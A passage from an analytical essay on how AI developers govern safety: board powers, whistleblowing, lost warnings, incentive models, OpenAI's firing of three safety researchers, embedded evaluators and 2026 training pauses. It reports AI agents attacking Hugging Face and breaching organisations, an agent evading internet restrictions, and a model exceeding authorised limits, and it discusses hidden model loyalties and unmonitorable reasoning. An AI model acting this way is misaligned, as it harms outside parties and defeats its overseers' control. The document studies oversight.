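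All three developers therefore left the first decision with management. OpenAI's committee has the clearest outside power over a particular launch. This power should be easier to use than the one the board tried in 2023, because delaying one model is less likely to make hundreds of people resign than dismissing their chief executive. But the committee still needs to hear about a problem before launch, and the published rules do not show how often anyone has used these powers.

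The balance may be shifting again. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic is selling shares to the public and that OpenAI has "somewhat embedded evaluators", meaning outside testers who work partly inside the company. These testers could tell directors what managers leave out, but public shareholders could make it harder for directors to order a long delay.

### Proposals for giving safety staff more power

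*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers adopt a scheme used in banking and other industries. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, while separate risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. An internal audit team checks whether both groups are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. Such a team could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they relied on messages that a colleague had secretly collected.

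Internal audit gives a board information but does not make it willing to act. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards found in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Auditors who understand advanced AI are also scarce, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) acknowledges in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what safeguards the US government would need if it took over the development of AGI, without recommending that it do so. She wants one team to estimate the risk and other people to decide what to do about it, because those who want a project to continue may skew their estimates. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council made the same distinction for hazardous chemicals but did not recommend separate staffs, since the two groups might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes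 justify separate teams that meet weekly.

A separate reporting line creates a similar trade-off inside a company. A head of safety who answers to the board is harder for the head of product to overrule, but may learn about a launch later. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, an essay on how AI companies could develop dangerous models cautiously, argues that whoever is responsible for safety culture needs the chief executive's clear backing, because product and research teams that do not believe in the plan may otherwise ignore it. Safety staff probably need a direct route to the board and enough contact with product teams to know what is happening.

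Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority under an act of Congress. She contrasts it mainly with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them. Large training runs and important internal uses of a model would need the AGI board's approval, with a supermajority required for decisions that may be impossible to undo.

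The voting rule determines whether a project's supporters or its opponents have to build a coalition. On a board of five, two worried members cannot stop a project by themselves if stopping it takes three votes, but they can if continuing it takes four. They would not have to prove that a model is dangerous, because Hastings-Woodhouse would require the developers to present evidence that it is safe.

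Legal power is not enough. OpenAI's board also had binding authority, but in 2023 the staff could threaten to continue the same work at Microsoft. A single national project might remove that option, but a board at one of several competing companies would still face the threat. The essay on cautious development similarly notes that researchers who disagree with a pause can take their skills elsewhere.

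Allowing short pauses is one way to make stopping easier. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, with increasingly senior approval needed to extend the pause. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. Because a saboteur could misuse this power, she suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which a safety team would quickly review. That would make sabotage harder, but the decision might come too late in an emergency.

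### Refusal as a safeguard, and how AI could remove it

Rivalry and divided authority can also prevent catastrophes. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. A leader who needs many people to carry out an abuse has to worry that some will refuse or tell outsiders.

Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 50 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the plan needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. But people influence one another, so the plan is more likely to succeed than these figures suggest when everyone is afraid, and less likely when one refusal encourages others.

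Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A person trying to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials or other staff. If AI systems can do that work and are built to obey one leader, the leader no longer needs the staff's consent. The same could happen inside an AI company, where a few executives might use their most capable models without relying on the researchers who would otherwise notice or object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that somebody could build hidden loyalties into a model that other organisations then use.

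The argument depends on models being obedient as well as capable. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and his colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind. A model that refused reliably might be a better check than a frightened employee. But the protection would be weak if the leader could retrain the model or switch to a version without the restriction, so the leader would have to share control over those changes.

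Another objection is that human staff are already a poor check on leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their collective power to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board fired him. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, in The Decoder, reports that when staff raised concerns about military contracts, Altman told them they did not get to "weigh in" on particular military operations. Still, employees who lose an argument can resign or speak publicly, and a leader who replaces them with obedient software removes even that limited pressure.

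Organisations may also adopt AI too slowly for the check to vanish suddenly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a fraud detection system that correctly identified fake companies for a tax department, which followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Slow adoption across a whole government is only partly reassuring, though, since a leader might need to replace with AI just the few units whose refusal would matter.

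Bullock and colleagues share the worry that automating officials' judgement could help a state become despotic. They also warn that a government that avoids advanced AI could lose authority to private groups that use it. They therefore favour institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

Requiring many people to cooperate can obstruct an emergency halt as easily as a coup. The better arrangement lets one worried engineer pause a training run but requires several people to agree before a model gains access to new systems. Those people must also be able to refuse without the leader replacing them with an AI system that will comply.

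## Warnings that do not reach the people who decide

Directors can veto a dangerous launch only if somebody tells them about the danger. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner read official reports on 84 accidents and found that disasters seldom come without warning. During what he called an *incubation period*, which can last for years, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone connecting them. Barkett and colleagues cite his phrase for this, "failures of foresight", and his explanation that people overlook early signs because of shared beliefs about what is dangerous.

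One of Turner's cases was a railway accident at Hixon, in Staffordshire, in 1968. Automatic barriers installed by British Railways at a level crossing gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train. A transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer needed about a minute to cross. An express train hit it, killing eleven people. The haulage company had written to British Railways in 1966, after another of its vehicles had a narrow escape at a similar crossing, and had received a dismissive reply. Nobody with the power to change the crossing compared what the railway knew about how fast trains arrived with what the hauliers knew about how slowly their loads moved.

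The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why competent people often fail to make such comparisons. In her study of the 1986 *Challenger* launch, she used the term *structural secrecy* for the way division of labour and hierarchy unintentionally hide safety information. Specialists in one team cannot easily read another team's results, and reports get shorter as they move upwards, so even honest summaries can leave out the reasons for worry. For example, a tester at an AI developer might write forty pages about a worrying result, her manager might send on one page, and the chief executive might see a line in a table marked "minor concerns".

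Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already work this way, because safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and see different information. They rely heavily on the public resignations of safety researchers as evidence. Researchers who resign publicly are the most likely to have had a warning ignored, so their departures cannot show how often warnings get through.

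### Five ways to lose a warning

Sometimes nobody records the warning. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, had got used to handling small faults informally and not reporting them. In other cases people record a sign but do not recognise what it means. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, two army radar operators detected a large group of aircraft and reported it by telephone. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

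A warning can also be held up on its way to the people who decide. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at the reactor's supplier wrote memos urging the company to alert its other customers, but the memos stalled between departments. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had the same supplier, and the operators made the same mistake.

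The remaining cases are harder to fix because someone resists the warning. A manager may hear it and discount it, as British Railways did with the hauliers' letter. Or someone may deliberately withhold it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the American aviation regulator about the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. A better reporting form would have helped at Three Mile Island, but it would do little to stop someone from deliberately hiding information.

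Outsiders often can't tell whether an organisation missed a warning or ignored it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's office in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) it was testing attacked the software company Hugging Face that July. Better monitoring would have addressed the problem only if staff missed the signs.

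### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a serious warning has to pass through four layers, such as a team leader, a department head, a vice-president and the chief executive's office. Each layer passes on 80% of the serious warnings it receives. The share that arrives is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or about 41%. Every manager in this chain can truthfully claim to pass on most warnings, yet the chief executive never hears about the majority of them.

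A *bypass channel* lets a worried employee skip the layers, for example by writing directly to a safety committee of the board. If the channel independently delivers a fraction *b* of serious warnings, the share that arrives by at least one route is

1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − *b*).

With *b* at 50%, the share is about 70%. Improving all four layers from 80% to 90% would raise it only to 66%, so a mediocre bypass helps slightly more than retraining the whole hierarchy.

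The benefit shrinks if the two routes fail together. An employee too frightened to tell her manager may also be too frightened to write to the board. If the bypass catches only a tenth of the warnings that the hierarchy loses, the share that gets through rises from 41% to 47%.

Warnings also differ in how easy they are to believe. Suppose half are obvious and half are ambiguous, and they must pass through four layers of an organisation. If each layer passes on all the obvious warnings but only 60% of the ambiguous ones, the chief executive receives every obvious warning and about 13% of the ambiguous ones. She could easily conclude that the system works, because she has received every warning she would have recognised at once.

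Layers of management do, however, filter out trivial concerns. Suppose staff raise 10 serious concerns and 1,000 trivial ones in a year, and each of four layers passes on 80% of the serious concerns but only 20% of the trivial ones. About four serious concerns and two trivial ones reach the directors. A channel that bypassed the hierarchy and carried half of all concerns would deliver five serious ones among 500 trivial ones, and directors would soon stop reading them. Such a channel therefore needs its own staff to sort the messages, independent of the managers whose judgement it is meant to check.

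### Secrecy against thieves and against oversight

During the Second World War the US Army told workers at its uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as little as possible about what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague visiting from Los Alamos found the workers storing uranium solution in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They did not know that uranium is dangerous in smaller quantities when mixed with water. Feynman had to get the army's permission to explain the physics before engineers could make the plant safe.

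AI developers face a similar conflict. Suppose each person who knows the details of a new model has a 2% chance of noticing a serious fault and a 0.1% chance of leaking the design. If 200 people know, the chance that somebody notices the fault is about 98%, and the chance of a leak is 18%. If 20 know, the chance of a leak falls to 2%, but the chance that somebody notices the fault falls to 33%. These figures assume that people are interchangeable. In practice, a developer can improve the chance of noticing the fault by choosing 20 people with different expertise, including some who have no stake in the launch.

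The threat of theft is real enough to make restrictions reasonable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the 2026 arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power the company uses. Anthropic therefore shows this information to selected outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

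A model's *architecture*, the basic design of its internal computation, is the hardest material to handle because competitors want it most and it can also determine whether people can supervise the model. Many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which staff can read for signs of deception. A design that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything could make the model more capable and harder to monitor.

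### Dissent, exit agreements and the law

An employee who objects supplies information that the official summary may have left out. If she resigns instead, her colleagues learn that something is wrong but often don't learn what it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, later estimated that about 14 of its roughly 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he described them as "individually giving up". He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk.

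Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo gave up his equity in OpenAI to remain free to criticise the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision and had never used it. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the terms.

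The dispute showed a weakness in judging a company by its critics. Such agreements silence people who have worked on the systems, and outsiders cannot know how many warnings they would have given. Transformer also cites a *Washington Post* report that the inquiry into Altman's conduct that followed the 2023 board crisis gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under it, developers may not use contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reports every month and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would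 have punished her anyway.

The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may fall outside it. The law also specifies who can receive a protected report, chiefly the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people with relevant authority inside the company. It does not include journalists or outside researchers.

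### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which *Hindustan Times* republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He said that, with OpenAI's permission, he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

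On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

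OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and had nothing to do with raising concerns. The leaders also endorsed the researchers' call for an industry-wide commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken policy more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

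The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she reported the mistake at once.

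OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three can report only what the company told them, so outsiders cannot establish its motive. Its willingness to endorse their proposals is weak evidence either way. A company could agree with employees and still find that they had broken a rule, or it could agree in public to limit the damage.

The motive for the dismissals may affect the flow of warnings less than what the remaining staff believe it was. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* observes that a company which had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so the denial does little to reassure employees. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. If such fear halved both the first layer's 80% and the bypass's 50% in the earlier calculation, the share of serious warnings that arrived would fall from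 70% to 40%. Written reasons for the dismissals and a clear rule about which channels staff may use with outside investigators would reduce the fear, even if the dismissals were justified.

### No-fault reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

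The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

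Barkett and colleagues recommend an equivalent for AI. It could work well for faults that several developers share, such as a weakness in the software that confines agents during tests. Anonymity would be much harder to protect, though. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but a particular test on an unreleased model might involve only six people, and their employer could easily guess who had described it.

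So far, developers have offered disclosure by the company. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework that favours revealing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. According to the same report, AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A promise to disclose helps only with incidents that managers know about. A no-fault scheme would also protect an engineer who caused an incident and would otherwise keep quiet about it.

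### Independent investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board is the model for independent investigation. It examines aviation accidents separately from the regulator and the industry, can compel companies to produce evidence, and publishes its findings. It makes recommendations but does not punish anyone, which gives witnesses more reason to speak openly.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had some of these features. METR, working with Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records and revealed the scale of the attack. But OpenAI decided how much the investigators could see, and they called their own work brief. Hindustan Times reports that one OpenAI research executive wanted to keep intellectual property from the investigators, while Korbak argued that they would get too little access. A company that has just had an embarrassing accident is a poor judge of how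 much access outside investigators should get.

Governments can demand more information, but they usually do so to assign blame. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, and the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, but the company's staff now have legal reasons to say as little as possible. A permanent investigator with similar powers and no role in punishment would avoid this problem. Congress would have to create one, and the bill that Reuters describes concerns security audits instead.

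### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters then reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms for giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR may publicly question any redaction without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

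OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains how the research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

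| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Staff should share information outside the excluded categories | Staff need OpenAI's prior approval to talk freely |
| Main exclusions | Architecture, customer data, legally privileged material | Internal Slack messages, among others |
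| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, but narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact secrets, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon.

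An evaluator needs access to a model to test it for dangerous behaviour, but finding a warning that managers have lost requires access to people and their messages. OpenAI's terms are much weaker on this second kind of access. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. He also quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish something an employee mentions in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over warnings that were supposed to bypass it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

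On present evidence, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its pledge, though its arrangement is only weeks old and it chose its own evaluators. Even METR cannot see Anthropic's model architectures, and architecture is the subject OpenAI's dismissed researchers most wanted outsiders to scrutinise. Evaluators can partly work around this by testing whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. But they can only run this test once the model exists, so while a company is still choosing a design, any warning about it has to come from employees who are allowed to know about it.

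## Incentives that reward speed over caution

An employee who is free to raise warnings may still have little reason to look for problems if her pay and promotion depend on other work. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a homeowner can see when a builder has finished the kitchen, but not how carefully he sealed the pipes behind the wall.

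An AI company contains a chain of these relationships. Shareholders rely on directors, directors on the chief executive, the chief executive on the heads of units, and the heads of units on researchers. The public also relies on the company to be careful, but it did not hire the company and can influence it mainly through the law.

### The multitask model

In early economic models, the agent usually had a single task, so a larger bonus led to more effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill the basic skills that exams measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

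The simplest version of the model makes five main assumptions:

- The agent divides her effort between two tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.
- She enjoys work up to a point. For a fixed wage she will work that much and divide her time as her employer asks.
- The employer can measure the results of one task, perhaps with some random error, but cannot measure the other at all.
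- Her pay is a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of measured output.
- Both tasks are valuable, and the whole job is worthless if she puts no effort into the unmeasured one.

Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the agent does not mind an uncertain income. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one task weakens as other tasks competing for the agent's attention become harder to measure.

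Consider a researcher who spends *c* hours a week making a model more capable, which her employer can measure, and *s* hours on safety, which it cannot. Let the value of her week to the company be

$500 × √(*s* × *c*),

and let the personal cost of her effort be

$5 × (*s* + *c* − 40)²,

which is lowest at 40 hours. On a fixed wage she works 40 hours and, at the company's request, splits them equally. The value is $500 × √(20 × 20), or $10,000.

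The company then offers $100 for each hour's worth of capability output. She works until the effort of another hour outweighs the $100, which happens at 50 hours. Since safety work earns no bonus, she spends all 50 on capability. The value of her week is now $500 × √(0 × 50) = $0, even though she works ten more hours and collects a $5,000 bonus.

In this example even a $1 bonus would make her stop safety work, because she doesn't care which task she does. Many real researchers do care which they do. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Someone like him would give up safety work only for a very large bonus, if at all.

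Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive, because it encourages the unmeasured task as well. An engineer who builds better tools for inspecting a model, for instance, may make both capability and safety work easier.

The assumption about measurement fits AI developers fairly well. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, a commentary on the industry, points out that speed and performance are easy to quantify, while averted disasters are very hard to. But outsiders know little about how these companies set bonuses and promotions, so the model shows how pay could draw people away from safety work but not how often it does.

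The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. A company might earn money for years from a model after doing too little safety work on it. A bonus for capability could then benefit the company while harming everyone else.

### Researchers, units and companies

One way to separate organisational failures from other bad incentives is to ask whether a chief executive would change a decision if she could see everything and direct every hour of work. If so, the organisation has failed to do what its own leader would want. Otherwise, the cause is her own goals or the pressures on the company.

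The example of the researcher shows an organisational failure, since the bonus leaves the company that pays it worse off. A perfectly run firm would drop the bonus or find a way to measure her safety work.

A whole unit's incentives can fail in the same way. A product team may get credit for the revenue from a launch, while the security team and the lawyers would have to deal with any accident and the whole company's reputation would suffer. The head of product then has a reason to press for a launch even if it would cost the company more than it earns. A chief executive with full information would charge the product team for the expected cost of accidents, or overrule it.

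As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else, with strong rewards only for the first. A separate safety team on fixed pay follows this advice, and the separation protects the team's time. However, the two workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model never have to agree on a launch date. In a real company, the capability team may come to the launch meeting with charts of its progress and a large bonus at stake, which makes it harder for the safety team to oppose.

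Even a perfectly run company would, as a whole, still have incentives to favour speed over caution. Suppose an hour of capability work earns $200, while an hour of safety work prevents $300 of expected harm, of which $100 would fall on the company and $200 on outsiders. The company gains more from the capability work, although the safety work is worth more to society. Competition makes this worse because a delay may also lose the company customers to a rival. Formal models of races study this problem by treating each developer as one actor.

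Pressure at this level can pass down through the others. A chief executive who fears a rival might set an early deadline, which becomes a unit's target, and the unit then rewards people who help to meet it. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans, warned that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

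### Testimony from OpenAI

Former employees have described production pressure at OpenAI for several years. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman reported. That July, three anonymous employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to Ayag's summary of the story for the news site Rappler. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged the work had been stressful.

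The Vanguard describes a friendlier account from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025. A small team had built Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks, and the company had tripled to more than 3,000 people within a year. He thought rapid growth broke everything, but he also said that many staff worked on safety and that OpenAI published too little of their work.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its frontier safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary.

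Robinson mainly criticised *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted developers to draw on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models would make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but that its pace made this nearly impossible.

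OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Robinson led the writing of safety reports, so he was well placed to see how launches affected them. His essay is better evidence that people were generally rushed than that a deadline caused a particular accident. To show that a deadline caused an accident, investigators would need internal records like those obtained from NASA after the *Challenger* disaster.

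His complaint also mixes two explanations. OpenAI's leaders openly chose iterative deployment, so a disaster that followed from it might be the result of their gamble. His difficulty in changing the method from inside sounds more like an organisational failure, since people who are always preparing the next launch have little time to question it.

Because critics are more likely to leave, evidence from people who have not resigned helps correct the bias in accounts from those who have. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They also write that until then staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. This praise is more credible because the three had good reason to criticise the company. Apparently, a company can allow considerable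 debate about safety and still move faster than many of the staff involved want.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for restraint. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), he calls racing forward regardless of the consequences absurd given the stakes, but argues that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. If staff and senior scientists both want more caution and the company still hurries, competition is a more likely cause than careless managers, although public statements of concern are easy to make.

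### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular risk reports.

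Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors continued. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) also attributes the policy change to competitive pressure, but treats the change as a weakening.

Kaplan's argument works if Anthropic's rivals would carry on regardless and would be less careful than Anthropic. In that case, a pause by Anthropic alone would delay dangerous models very little, and the company would lose money and influence it might use to make them safer. But every developer can believe the same about its own rivals. If three companies each think the other two are more reckless, none of them will stop first, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

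The revision also changes the bargaining inside the company. Under the old policy, a worried employee had to show only that the safeguards were inadequate. She may now also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead, and the research and product teams are likely to know more about that than she does. But the revision is not itself an organisational failure, because Anthropic's leaders changed the rule deliberately and gave reasons that a perfectly run company in the same race might also give.

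### When developers did stop

OpenAI's reply to Robinson had some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Month | Developer | What it stopped | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
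| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | It had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |
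| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to the company |

The August pauses came after outsiders had been harmed, and may also have come later than OpenAI's own rules required. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported that the attack might have put the models in a risk category that called for a temporary halt (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its internal red lines*). OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. Ten days later, by its own account to Fortune (2026) and other reporters, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

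The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September training pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The accounts therefore differ on whether OpenAI reacted to a small breach before it did serious damage, or reacted after its agents had already targeted other people's systems.

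The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution. OpenAI gave up a release that was weeks away, though no harm from the model was publicly known. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had voiced. If so, a warning reached people with the power to stop the launch, and they acted on it.

Anthropic's delay in November was the most clearly preventive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November, 11 days after the company raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder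 to steal. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He considered six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. OpenAI accepted a different kind of delay in September when it postponed its sale of shares until 2027, citing safety, as WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports.

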